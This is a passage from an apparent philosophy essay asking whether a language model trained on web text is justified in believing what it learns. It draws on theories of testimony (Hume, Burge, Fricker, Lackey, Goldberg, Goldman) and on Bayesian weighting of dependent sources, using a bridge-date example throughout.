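which is lowest when p = ¾. The loss is then about 0.56. If the model settled on 1923 with 99% confidence, the loss would rise to about 1.16. The best strategy is to match the share of pages that give each date, and a model that makes up its mind does worse. If the style of a page shows where it comes from, the model can do better still by predicting 1932 on archive pages and 1923 on travel pages.

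A person could do all this without believing any of it. An anthropologist, for example, may be able to predict exactly what a villager will say about the village's gods while thinking it all false. Pretraining directly rewards only the prediction. By contrast, a hearer who accepts a statement takes it to be true, and if she accepts that the bridge opened in 1923, she can't consistently accept that it opened in 1932.

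Training and acceptance also differ in how surprise affects them. If a stranger says it is snowing on Miami Beach, the claim's implausibility is itself a reason to object. In training, surprise has the opposite effect. A network calculates its probabilities from a score for each token, and gradient descent pushes up the score of the token that comes next with a strength of 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. If we treat the year as a single token, a model that already gives 1923 a probability of 90% gets a push of 0.10, while a model that gives it 2%, because it has learned 1932 from other pages, gets a push of 0.98. This doesn't mean that a model ends up holding implausible claims more firmly. Later updates may push the other way, and the most implausible of Slocum and colleagues' false facts held up worst.

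An update is also a tiny change in probabilities, whereas accepting a statement normally means believing it outright, so it may be a mistake to look for acceptance in any single update. When the fine-tuned model outputs "1923" in reply to the tourist, without attributing it to travel sites, it uses a pattern in what people write as an answer about the bridge. If anything in the process corresponds to taking a statement as true, it is probably this use of what the model has learned.

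People may not trust purely by default either. Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues that hearers inevitably rely on a background of memories, concepts and other beliefs as well as on the speaker's word. He takes this as a strong reason to modify or reject non-reductionism. A page's effect on a model likewise depends on weights that all the earlier pages have shaped. But a model trained only on text got that background from other pages, and its training didn't involve judging those either.

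Another kind of non-reductionism fits training less well. On the assurance view, which Richard Moran defends, a speaker entitles the hearer to believe her by giving the hearer her word and taking responsibility for its truth. A model is more like an eavesdropper, since the people who wrote about the bridge were presumably addressing human readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an eavesdropper can't complain if the statement turns out to be false, but seems to have the same evidence as the hearer. So being addressed probably doesn't make much difference to what anyone is justified in believing.

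### The blogger and the notebook

Elizabeth Fricker calls default trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In one of her examples, a reader finds a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website and knows nothing for or against the blogger. Non-reductionism seems to permit the reader to believe the claim, but Fricker thinks this would be irresponsible.

Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens from another planet drop a notebook. It appears to be in English, and it reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence that the report is false, but she also has no reason to think that the language really is English or that the aliens were not being ironic. Lackey concludes that the reader needs positive reasons before she can justifiably believe the report.

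Some non-reductionists don't share this intuition and think she may believe the notebook. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Green replies by comparing her case to perception. In his example, someone suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar place and sees objects through what looks like a window but could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If this person may trust her eyes without first ruling out the screen, Green asks, why must the reader of the notebook have positive reasons?

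The notebook is a harder case for Burge than for Reid or Coady, because its sentences are intelligible and apparently presented as true. Reid's argument concerns dispositions that human beings share, and Coady's concerns people from whom we could have learned a language, so either of them could refuse to trust the aliens and still trust people. But that reason for refusing trust doesn't apply to the blogger, who is human and writes ordinary English, and a web corpus contains many pages like the blogger's.

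### Staying alert to defeaters

Sanford Goldberg describes Polyanna, who believes everyone. Erika tells her something she has no reason to doubt. On the simplest version of non-reductionism, Polyanna's belief is justified. But she would have believed Erika even if she had excellent reasons for doubt, and Goldberg thinks a theory of testimony must count her belief as unjustified.

Goldberg and David Henderson therefore add the condition that a hearer must be alert to defeaters, so that if there were one she would notice it and respond. She still needs no evidence that the speaker is reliable. Being alert needn't take conscious effort. Goldberg suggests that people constantly and unconsciously check new statements against what they already believe, and start to think about a statement only when they find a conflict. Fricker also requires hearers to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness,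 but she regards this as incompatible with a presumptive right to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if her monitoring takes no special effort either, there no longer seems to be a difference between the two sides.

Whether people can meet such a requirement is partly a question for psychologists. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber argue from results in social psychology that people are not very good at telling when a statement is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a problem for reductionists, who hold that hearers need good reasons to think a statement reliable. Poor detection also threatens Goldberg and Henderson's condition, since a hearer who can't recognise a defeater is hardly alert to it. Dan Sperber and colleagues, however, argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation. Some of these draw on the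 abilities people use to choose partners for cooperation, such as keeping track of who is reliable and watching for cheats.

These positions may be compatible. A listener could be bad at spotting a liar by his fidgeting but good at noticing when a story contradicts what she knows. Only the second ability matters much for a model trained on text.

Herbert questions whether alertness is necessary. He argues that social norms make honest statements far more common than dishonest ones, so believing people without monitoring them is already a reliable process. Suppose an alert hearer rejects half of the false statements she hears and mistakenly rejects one in ten of the true ones. If 950 of every 1,000 statements are true, she forms 855 true beliefs and 25 false ones, so she is right about 97% of the time. Polyanna, who believes every statement, would be right 95% of the time and would have 95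 more true beliefs. If only 600 of the 1,000 are true, the alert hearer is right about 73% of the time and Polyanna 60%.

Polyanna gets more truths than falsehoods in both cases, so Herbert is right that she doesn't need to be alert if that is all reliability requires. But the 13-point gap is hard to dismiss. Goldman adds the condition that a belief isn't justified if another reliable process available to the believer would have led her to give it up, which would count against many of Polyanna's beliefs. Herbert agrees that monitoring would be worthwhile under a standard that compares a process with its available alternatives, but he rejects that standard because he thinks its other implications are unacceptable.

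His premise about honesty is also weaker for web text than for conversation. The three travel writers who copied the date 1923 may all have been sincere, and a corpus with very few lies can still contain many errors.

### What alertness would require in training

For Goldberg and Henderson, a hearer's alertness depends on what she would do if there were a defeater. We can apply the same test to training. Suppose we add to the corpus a page where one of the travel sites admits that it never checked the date. If training were alert, the finished model would be less likely to answer "1923" than one trained without that page.

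Ordinary gradient descent doesn't guarantee this. The update makes the words of the admission more probable, as it would the words of any other page. It may or may not also weaken the model's tendency to give the date when a tourist asks about the bridge, so researchers have to measure what a model does when a claim loses its support.

To respond to a conflict between sources, a model would first have to detect it. If the model has learned 1932 from the archive, it gives 1923 a low probability when it reaches a travel page. That is some evidence of a conflict, but the model also gives a low probability to a true date it has never seen, so it would have to distinguish new claims from conflicting ones. The conflict would then have to change what the model learns from the page, for instance by making it associate 1923 with travel sites rather than with the bridge. As the figures for the push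 on a token's score show, the standard rule raises the score more strongly when the token's probability is low.

Alertness would also have to extend to pages the model has already trained on. If the archive's page comes up a week after the travel pages, the model can't reread them. Burge holds that a defeater removes an entitlement only if it is available to the person. It is unclear whether a page a model trained on last week is available to it in this sense. The page may have made "1932" more probable without leaving anything the model could use as a reason to doubt 1923.

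Other people might watch for false statements on the model's behalf. Goldberg argues that a young child can gain knowledge from testimony, even if she cannot yet recognise defeaters, because reliable adults shield her from false statements. On his view, whether the child knows something depends partly on other people's thinking. Developers who filter a corpus could play a similar role, though they would have to catch false claims as well as bad writing.

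A perfectly alert model would recognise that the archive and the travel sites can't both be right about when the bridge opened, but it could not tell from this which date was correct. Each date would be a reason to doubt the other, so the model would lose its default right to believe either until it found a reason to trust one source over the other.

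## The demand for independent evidence of reliability

A model that finds the archive and the travel sites in conflict needs a reason to trust one over the other. A non-reductionist thinks it needs that reason only because the sources disagree. A reductionist thinks the model always needs a reason to trust a page, even when no other source contradicts it.

### Hume's standard

Hume based trust in witnesses on experience. He thought we learn how often reports are right just as we learn that a week in June usually has better weather than a week in December. Experience has taught us that people remember things fairly well, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying.

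On this view, trust in testimony should vary with its past reliability. Hume suggests subtracting the failures from the successes, so that a hundred successes against fifty failures leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one make us fairly sure. He also lists circumstances that should lower our confidence, such as when witnesses contradict each other, stand to gain, hesitate, or insist too forcefully.

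This explains why the fan's friend deserves more belief than the stranger, which default trust leaves unexplained. Reductionists can also point out that false statements are common on many subjects. Fricker (1994) argues in *Against Gullibility* that if a significant share of things of some kind lack a feature, it is irrational to infer that a particular one has it just because it is of that kind. So the fact that somebody has asserted something isn't enough by itself to justify believing it. Jonathan Adler, another defender of reductionism, held that adults can usually meet the demand for independent evidence without effort, because they have a lifetime's experience of testimony turning out right.

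### Checking testimony in general

Global reductionism is the view that a hearer needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend tells her he got a puppy, she reasons that people mostly say true things, so he probably has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three objections.

One problem is that the evidence is circular. A hearer checks what Alice says by asking Bill, and checks whether Bill is reliable by asking Carly. To check Carly, the hearer must go back to Alice or Bill, or ask a fourth person. Coady found a similar circularity in Hume. Hume rejects reports of people rising from the dead because this "has never been observed, in any age or country", but he could only know from testimony what people in other ages had observed.

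Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, considers a way to meet this demand, which he calls the telescope defence. I check what my acquaintances say against what I have seen for myself. Once I have found them reliable, I trust their judgement about whom else to believe, and those people's judgement in turn. Lipton thinks this is precarious, because a few direct checks have to support belief in a vast number of strangers. If each judgement about whom to trust were right nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five judgements in a chain would be right only 59% of the time.

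Another objection is that nobody has checked enough facts at first hand. Few people have confirmed anything in history or medicine for themselves. James Van Cleve, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that it matters how many of his checks succeeded, not what proportion of his beliefs he has checked. He has seen the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal, and thousands of times he has found beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall where someone told him it would be. Tomoji Shogenji adds that we test testimony whenever we rely on it. A train that arrives on schedule slightly confirms that timetables are reliable, even if nobody set out to check them.

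Statistics partly supports Van Cleve. If a source is wrong 1% of the time, the probability that 300 randomly chosen statements are all right is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. So 300 correct statements without an error are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, whether the source has made ten thousand statements or ten million. But the statements must be chosen at random, and directions to the beer are not a random sample of what people tell each other.

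The objection from variety is that a hearer would learn little about any particular statement from the average reliability of all testimony. Your friends are probably very reliable about what music they like and less so about politics. People who write about Greece 2,500 years ago are in a different position from people who describe the next room. This objection seems the most damaging of the three, because it would remain even if the hearer could check as many statements as she liked.

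### One speaker at a time

Fricker agrees that a global reduction is hopeless, because children have to trust people before they have a language or a picture of the world to check anything against. But she thinks a hearer doesn't need a global reduction, only evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. This view is called local reductionism.

She rejects an argument for default trust, which is that people gain knowledge from testimony but generally can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to trust without confirmation. She disputes the premise that they can't confirm it. She defines a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement if the speaker is sincere in making it and competent on the matter. Competence here means that if the speaker sincerely made the statement, it would be true. People can often judge this. Someone who is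 notoriously inaccurate may still be right about what they had for breakfast, and a generally reliable person may be wrong about something in which they are emotionally involved.

On Fricker's account, a hearer monitors every speaker but may assume he is sincere unless she notices signs that he isn't. She may also assume he is competent on everyday matters, such as his name, his job and the familiar objects in front of him, because people are nearly always right about these. On other subjects, she needs to know something about his abilities or circumstances. Herbert's argument that monitoring is redundant where honesty is common doesn't fully answer Fricker, who wants the hearer to be able to defend her belief as well as to be right most of the time.

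The opening of a bridge before the writer was born is not an everyday matter in this sense, so neither a travel writer who gives 1923, however sincere, nor the archivist gets credit by default. But a reader who knows how archives keep their records has the kind of specific knowledge that Fricker asks for.

The reader presumably learned about archives from other people. Fricker can allow this, because by establishing a speaker's general trustworthiness without circularity she means establishing it without relying on that same speaker's testimony. Lipton separates two kinds of reductionism. On a "premise-reductive" account, every justified belief traces back to evidence that is free of testimony. On a "rule-reductive" account, the hearer can use things she has been told as premises if she reasons from them by the same rules she applies to other evidence. Lipton considers premise-reduction probably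 impossible and defends rule-reduction. Both Fricker and Lipton therefore ask for less than positive reasons in the strict sense, which can't rest on testimony at all.

### Directions from a stranger

Suppose a visitor to a new country asks a passer-by where her hotel is, and he says it is three blocks down the road. She seems justified in believing him, but she knows almost nothing about him or about how honestly people in the area answer such questions. Critics therefore say that local reductionism wrongly implies she isn't justified.

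Lipton's answer is inference to the best explanation, which means inferring whatever would, if true, best explain the evidence. The visitor should believe the passer-by if the best explanation of his words includes the hotel being where he says it is. The passer-by has nothing to gain by lying, and he is unlikely to be confused because people usually know the streets they walk along. Tim Kenyon similarly argues that a hearer who knows little about a speaker can still use the context. If the man is carrying groceries and points without hesitation, he probably lives nearby.

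People asking for directions don't seem to reason like this. Lipton discusses a ticket seller who says that a return to Sheffield costs £36. The traveller believes her at once, but he would not have believed 36 pence or £36,000. Lipton suggests that people accept statements by default until something triggers a closer look. He admits that the example doesn't prove that the traveller made an inference, since Lipton himself wouldn't believe his eyes if he saw pink elephants dancing around his office. The ticket example shows that acceptance depends on what people already believe, and a non-reductionist can agree with that.

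The method does distinguish between the pages about the bridge. The archive's page may say 1932 because somebody recorded the opening at the time. The travel pages say 1923 because their writers copied it from an earlier page. We can fully explain why they say 1923 without mentioning when the bridge opened, so any reason to believe that date has to come from whoever wrote the earlier page.

### Children who have checked very little

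In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a father tells his five-year-old that Australia is a large country that takes up a whole continent. She believes him, and most people would say she now knows it. But she has not checked enough of her father's statements to infer that he is right about continents, so both global and local reductionism seem to imply that her belief is unjustified. Van Cleve accepts this implication and says that small children's beliefs from testimony are justified only in a practical sense, which is a serious drawback for reductionism.

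Lackey (2005), in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, argues that a version of the objection counts equally against non-reductionism, which requires that a hearer have no undefeated defeater. A child too young to appreciate a reason for believing her father is also too young to appreciate a reason for doubting him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is that a child who can't look for defeaters has no duty to. Another is that children may understand reasons well enough but have too little evidence, because they have checked only a few people in a small part of the world. The second reply seems stronger, because it means the objection doesn't depend on what children can understand.

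*Entitled to trust philosophical frameworks and evidence from children* reports that children tend to trust from an early age, but also respond to inaccurate messages, characteristics of the speaker and positive reasons for trust. However, Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) found that a bias towards trusting testimony lasted beyond preschool age, particularly when the testimony was uncertain. In their study, children aged four to nine searched for rewards while receiving testimony of varying reliability.

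In *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*, Graham concludes that neither Lackey's argument nor the evidence of selective trust saves reductionism. Reductionism requires a child to have reasons for trust, to have justified them without testimony, and to use them in forming her belief. A child who stops listening to someone who keeps making mistakes has responded to a reason for doubt, but it doesn't follow that her trust in everyone else rests on reasons that meet these requirements.

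### The circularity objection for a model

The circularity objection looks even worse for a model than for a person:

1. A model trained only on text learns about the world only from its corpus.
2. Everything in the corpus is testimony.
3. So any evidence the model has about whether a source is reliable rests on testimony.
4. Positive reasons cannot rest on testimony.
5. So the model has no positive reasons, and if reductionism is true, nothing it has learned from its corpus is justified.

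Premise 1 describes pretraining on text well enough, but many models also learn from images or from answers that software has checked.

Premise 2 is false as it stands, since a corpus can contain readings from automatic instruments. Such readings hardly help, because a column of river levels looks like any other column of numbers unless some text explains what it is. The corpus's own wording is a better exception, because a model trains on the words directly and doesn't need testimony that a page gives the date as 1932. Lipton notes that a person's bare observation that a witness said something may not depend on testimony either.

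A model therefore has first-hand evidence of what people write, and its expectations about this are continually confirmed. It might seem that Shogenji's argument now applies, and that each correct prediction slightly confirms the reliability of the corpus. But a traveller's trust in a timetable is confirmed by a train, and a model's only by more timetables. (Whether agreement between pages is ever a sign that they are right is a separate question.)

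Step 3 fails for claims that a model can work out for itself. If a page states that 17 × 24 = 408, a model that can multiply doesn't need to trust the page. This is true even if the model learned to multiply from text, just as a pupil who learned multiplication from a teacher can later check a calculation without relying on the teacher's word. Similarly, Burge argued that we have to see the writing on the page to follow a proof, but that seeing it is not part of what justifies the theorem.

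Premise 4 is part of the definition of positive reasons, and Fricker and Lipton would replace it with something weaker. On their versions, a model could use other pages about archives to judge the page about the bridge. Fricker defends this by saying that we can criticise our methods only from within our whole system of beliefs. But a person's system includes much that she has seen and touched. If a text-only corpus gave a consistently wrong account of how archives work, the model might have nothing to correct it with.

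Given the strict definition, the argument shows that a text-only model isn't justified in believing most claims that can't be settled by calculation or proof, such as when a bridge opened. It doesn't show that the model has no justified beliefs.

### Evidence that does not depend on anyone's word

Several kinds of evidence could reach a model without passing through testimony, though each has limits:

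- Arithmetic can expose an error within a page. If a travel site says that the bridge opened in 1923 and celebrated its 75th anniversary in 2007, at least one of these is wrong, as the anniversary fell in 1998. The sum doesn't reveal which.
- Running code tests claims about code. If a manual says that a function sorts a list from smallest to largest, a model with access to a computer can run it and see. But a program that prints "1932" is evidence only of what its author typed.
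- A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. This settles whether the formal statement is a theorem. Somebody still has to make sure that the statement means what its English description says.
- Tools vary. A calculator's result isn't testimony, while a search engine mostly returns more pages.
- Images and sensors come closest to perception. A photograph may show a plaque reading "Opened 1932", which is good evidence of what the plaque reads, but the plaque is testimony from whoever put it up. A photograph of the river without a bridge would count against 1923 if something in the picture showed that it was taken in 1925.

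More of this evidence may become available. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect future systems to learn continuously by interacting with their surroundings, and mention current research on simulated environments and on learning through a physical body. Evidence from a simulation is doubtful, however, because the simulation reflects its programmers' beliefs. If they believed that gravity follows an inverse cube law, experiments on gravity inside the simulation would confirm their mistake.

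The timing of the evidence also matters. A sensor reading in the prompt can support an answer in that conversation, but it doesn't change the weights. Training on answers that software has checked does change them, and it may correct false arithmetic that the model learned from web pages. This training directly teaches the model which answers are right, not which websites to trust.

### Whether good sums support a date

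Suppose the archive's page lists the bridge as having three 40-metre spans and a total length of 120 metres, or 394 feet. A model can confirm both the total and the conversion. One travel page lists the same three spans but gives their total as 130 metres. The archive may therefore seem more likely to be right about the opening date too.

The objection from variety counts against any broad version of this inference. Success on a million sums is almost no evidence of reliability about dates in general, because sums require calculation while dates require access to records. Van Cleve's point about samples doesn't help, since the sums are not a random sample from a set of claims that includes dates.

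A narrower inference is more promising. Correct sums are some evidence of a careful writer, and a careful writer is more likely to have looked up the date. But a careful writer can also copy a wrong date accurately. To find out how strong this evidence is, someone would have to compare websites whose figures add up with websites whose figures don't and see which get more dates right, and that requires a way of checking dates.

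A person could do this without relying on testimony, at least for new bridges, by attending some openings and later checking which websites gave the right day. Applying the result to a bridge from the 1920s or 1930s would still be an extrapolation, because record-keeping may have changed, but a much smaller one than extrapolating from multiplication. A model trained only on text can't attend openings, but its developers can, and they also decide which pages it learns from.

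### What quality filters select for

To build a classifier that scores web pages for quality, developers collect text they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles and books, along with a sample of ordinary web pages. The classifier learns which words and phrases are more common in the good text. It might raise a page's score for "nineteenth century" and lower it for "click here". The developers then run it over the whole collection of web pages and discard those below some score.

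A newer method starts with ratings from a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, a large model rated several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for usefulness in teaching. The developers then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings and kept the pages it scored at 3 or above.

Neither kind of classifier checks a date against records, but filtering could still help indirectly if accurate pages tended to be better written. The effect on accuracy follows from a simple rule:

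odds of a right date after filtering = odds before × (share of right pages kept ÷ share of wrong pages kept).

Suppose, as before, that 85% of the dates on the web are right. If a filter keeps 60% of the pages with right dates and 50% of those with wrong ones, about 87% of the remaining dates are right. To raise that share to 98%, the filter would have to be nearly nine times as likely to keep a page with a right date as one with a wrong date.

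Some evidence suggests that style and accuracy are only loosely related. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and found that its scores did not correspond to factuality. The filter favoured student newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. That filter is an old design, and a language model used as a judge may give a page a lower score if it detects that the page is false. But it can detect the falsehood only because of what it learned from its own corpus, so the circularity objection now applies to the judge.

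### Whether developers can have the reasons for the model

Suppose a developer attends bridge openings, finds that archives record them accurately and travel sites often don't, and removes the travel sites from the corpus. The model now learns only the archives' date, 1932. The developer has positive reasons to trust archives on such dates, but it is less clear that the model has any.

Individualism is the view that whether a hearer's belief is justified depends only on facts about the hearer. Reductionists are individualists, because they think the justification consists in an inference the hearer makes. They would say the model has no more reason to believe 1932 than if a careless developer had picked the same pages at random. The model's developer could add a document explaining how she chose the corpus, but for the model this would be more testimony.

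Anti-individualists think that the justification of a hearer's belief can also depend on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a pair of cases from Sanford Goldberg. Wilma has known Fred for years as a reliable speaker, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one case, Fred knows this. In the other, Fred has for once made the story up, and it happens to be true. Everything in Wilma's mind is the same in both cases, but she seems to have knowledge only in the first. Goldberg concludes that the justification of her belief depends partly on how Fred came to say what he did.

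The case is even clearer with models, because two models can be identical in a way that two people can't. Suppose two developers train the same network on identical pages in the same order and end up with the same weights. The first developer's page came from an archive that used the city's records. The second's came from an archivist who had lost the records and guessed 1932, which happened to be right. An individualist has to give both models' beliefs the same status, while an anti-individualist can say that only the first model's belief is properly supported, although no test of the models could tell them apart.

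David Barnett objects to views of this kind with an example of two drivers' reports. Rebecca, who is reliable, says that traffic is bad on one road, and Umar, who is unreliable, says that another road is clear. The hearer has no reason to think either driver more reliable than the other, so it seems odd to say that he is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. A model would be in the same position if it learned one bridge's date from an archive and another's from a travel site, without any sign of which source was which.

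The disagreement may partly be about what justification requires. If a justified belief is one that came from a reliable process, then careful selection of the training text can help, because it changes what the model learns, which a check on the finished model's answers does not. Marchal and colleagues take a reliabilist view of this kind, on which an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it tracks the truth reliably. If justification instead requires having reasons, the developer's reasons for trusting the text do not become the model's.

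### Hybrid views

Some philosophers combine parts of both theories. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2008 that the speaker must actually be reliable and that the hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. This would rule out believing the aliens' notebook, where the reader has no reasons at all, while asking less of a child than standard reductionism does.

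The archive's page meets the speaker's side of the requirement if the archivist is reliable. Three spans that add up correctly might be just enough to meet the model's side, since the reasons can be weak. The travel pages could fail even if their figures also added up, because the requirement depends on whether the writers, or the page they copied, were reliable about dates. Of the views that require the model to have reasons, Lackey's is probably the most favourable to it. But her view makes the status of a belief depend on something the model may be unable to detect, so Barnett's objection has some force here too.

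Elizabeth Fricker proposed a different compromise in 1995, under which adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told, while children may believe it as long as they have no reason not to. If pretraining is like childhood, the same allowance might cover the text a model learns from.

Pretraining resembles early childhood in that both begin without any means of telling good sources from bad. A child acquires her language and her picture of the world together, from the same people, before she can assess any of them. Fricker (1994) calls this condition simple trust, in which the child believes whatever she understands and doesn't yet have the idea that a speaker could be wrong.

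But a child, unlike a model in pretraining, can check some of what she is told, for example by looking under the bed when someone says the cat is there. Her parents also choose what to tell her and correct particular mistakes, which is closer supervision than filtering pages by style. Adults get only some of their beliefs from childhood, whereas a model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining. Fricker meant her allowance for children to cover a passing stage, but applied to pretraining it would cover nearly everything the model believes about the world.

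It is also unclear when a model would become a mature hearer, who for Fricker is someone who understands that what people say may be false and that a speaker therefore needs to be trustworthy. A fine-tuned model can explain why a city archive is a better source for a date than a travel site. If that counts as understanding, the lighter standard no longer applies to the model, and it needs reasons for what it accepted earlier. An adult who discovers that her uncle invented his stories can go back over what he told her and stop believing it. To do the same with the bridge's date, the model would have to know that it got 1923 from a travel site.

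## Weighing a claim by the reliability and independence of its sources

Suppose a model's prompt contains all four pages about the bridge, each labeled with the name of its website. The model can see where both dates come from, but it still has to work out how much weight to give one archive against three travel sites, and whether it matters that the travel writers copied their date. Probability theory can answer both questions if we can estimate each source's reliability, which is the probability that it states the truth on a given kind of question.

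### Bayes' rule for several sources

Let H be the claim that the bridge opened in 1932, and let E be the evidence, which here is the set of dates on the pages. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H once we have E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E),

where P(E | H) is the probability of finding this evidence if H is true. The same rule applies to not-H. If we divide one equation by the other, P(E) cancels out:

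P(H | E) ÷ P(not-H | E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H)].

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 3 mean a probability of 3/4. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Under the rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

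Two sources are independent if, given the truth, an error by one does not make the same error by the other more likely. The probability that independent sources give a certain set of answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so their likelihood ratios multiply too:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × ... × Lₖ.

### The bridge worked out

Suppose that the right year is either 1932 or 1923 and that both are equally likely at the start, so the odds are 1. The archive, with a reliability of 0.9, gives 1932 with probability 0.9 if that is the right year and 0.1 if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio for 1932 is 9. A travel site with a reliability of 0.6 gives 1923 with probability 0.4 if the right year is 1932 and 0.6 if it is 1923, so its likelihood ratio for 1932 is 2/3.

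If the three travel writers had each looked up the date independently, the odds for 1932 would be 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/3, a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73.

In fact, all three sources copied one earlier page. If they copied it faithfully, they would give 1923 whenever the page did, so together they are no stronger evidence than the page alone. If the page also has a reliability of 0.6, the odds for 1932 are 9 × 2/3 = 6, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

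A simple count of pages gives 1932 a probability of 0.25. Pretraining pushes a model toward the same figure when the model can't tell the pages apart.

The result depends heavily on the archive. If its reliability falls to 0.6, its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.5:

| Archive's reliability | 1932 if the travel sites are independent | 1932 if they copied one page | 1932 by a count of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
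| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If the travel sites copied their date, they count as one source. At the lower reliability figure, that source and the archive are equally reliable, so the two dates are equally probable. The archive would need a reliability of about 0.77 for its date to be as probable as theirs if the travel sites were independent.

Often nobody knows whether the writers copied. If there is an even chance that they did, and the archive's reliability is again 0.9, the probability of 1932 is 0.84. That is much closer to the figure for copying than to the figure for independence, because the sites' agreement is itself evidence of copying. Faithful copies always agree, while three independent sites that are each right 60% of the time would all agree only 28% of the time.

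Copying matters even more when there are many possible wrong answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give a formula for this. If a source has reliability A and there are n equally likely wrong answers, the answer it gives gets a weight of

nA ÷ (1 − A).

The combined weight of independent sources that agree is the product of their weights, and an answer that no source gives has a weight of 1. With ten possible wrong years, the archive's weight is 90 and a travel site's is 15. Three independent travel sites that agreed would have a combined weight of 3,375, because sites that got the year wrong would rarely give the same wrong year. The probability of 1932, the archive's year, would then be 0.03, but it would be 0.79 if the three sites had copied one page.

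The assumption that all wrong years are equally likely is doubtful for this bridge, because 1923 is 1932 with the last two digits swapped, and several careless writers could make that mistake independently.

### Goldman on numbers

Counting the pages that support a claim means treating each page as separate evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice may count experts in the same way when they disagree. If every opinion deserves some trust by default, each extra person on one side seems to add weight, so a novice who knows nothing else about the experts should side with the larger group.

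Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Similarly, someone who hears a rumour from one person and then from three more who merely passed it on has no more reason to believe it than after hearing it the first time.

He supports this with the likelihood ratio. Suppose that X and Y both believe H. The ratio for their two beliefs together is

Learning that sources X and Y both believe a claim H multiplies the odds of H by this likelihood ratio: [P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)].

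The first bracket is the ratio for X's belief alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing.

This holds even if Y doesn't always follow X. If Y takes up 80% of X's beliefs, but is no more likely to take up the true ones than the false ones, the second bracket is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. An example is a travel writer who copies dates from another site but drops one in five to save space.

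Y's agreement with X adds weight to a claim only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief independently of X, as when two people separately witness an event or run separate experiments. Or Y may have heard X's reasons, looked for objections that X never considered, and agreed only after finding that they failed.

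A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. Goldman thinks a novice would have no reason to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. He assumes that the novice knows roughly how each group forms its beliefs, and that creationists depend more on their leaders. A novice who didn't know this would have much less evidence for choosing between them.

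The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent until there is evidence that they aren't. This resembles default trust, except that the novice presumes the experts are independent rather than that their claims are true. Goldman replies that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, so independence is a poor default. His reply seems even stronger for web pages, since copying a date from another site takes a few seconds.

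### When a dependent source still adds weight

Some philosophers think that Goldman's conclusion is too sweeping. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that it is generally true that dependent opinions add nothing. Jennifer Lackey has also argued that they can count. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, examines her argument through a story about a logic exam. (These are not the C. A. J. Coady and David Barnett of earlier sections.)

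In the story, Chad copies an answer from Beth. If he checks it before writing it down, the answer has passed an extra test. If he doesn't check it but copied Beth because he had found her reliable, his copying is some evidence of her reliability. Either way, an onlooker seems to learn something from Chad's agreement.

Barnett accepts both points but still defends the view that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing. His test is whether someone who knew Beth's answer could have predicted Chad's with certainty. If Chad copies blindly, they could, and his answer adds no evidence. If he catches half of Beth's mistakes, he might have disagreed with her, so his agreement is some evidence that she is right.

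We can calculate how much a partly dependent source adds. Suppose that the earlier page about the bridge turns up and gives 1923, as expected. One of the travel writers checked the date before copying it, and her checks catch half of all wrong dates and never reject a right one. Her page therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 in favour of 1923. Even though she copied the date, her page is better evidence than an independent travel site, which has a ratio of only 1.5. It lowers the probability of 1932 from 0.86 to 0.75. If all three writers had made separate checks of this quality, the probability would fall to 0.43.

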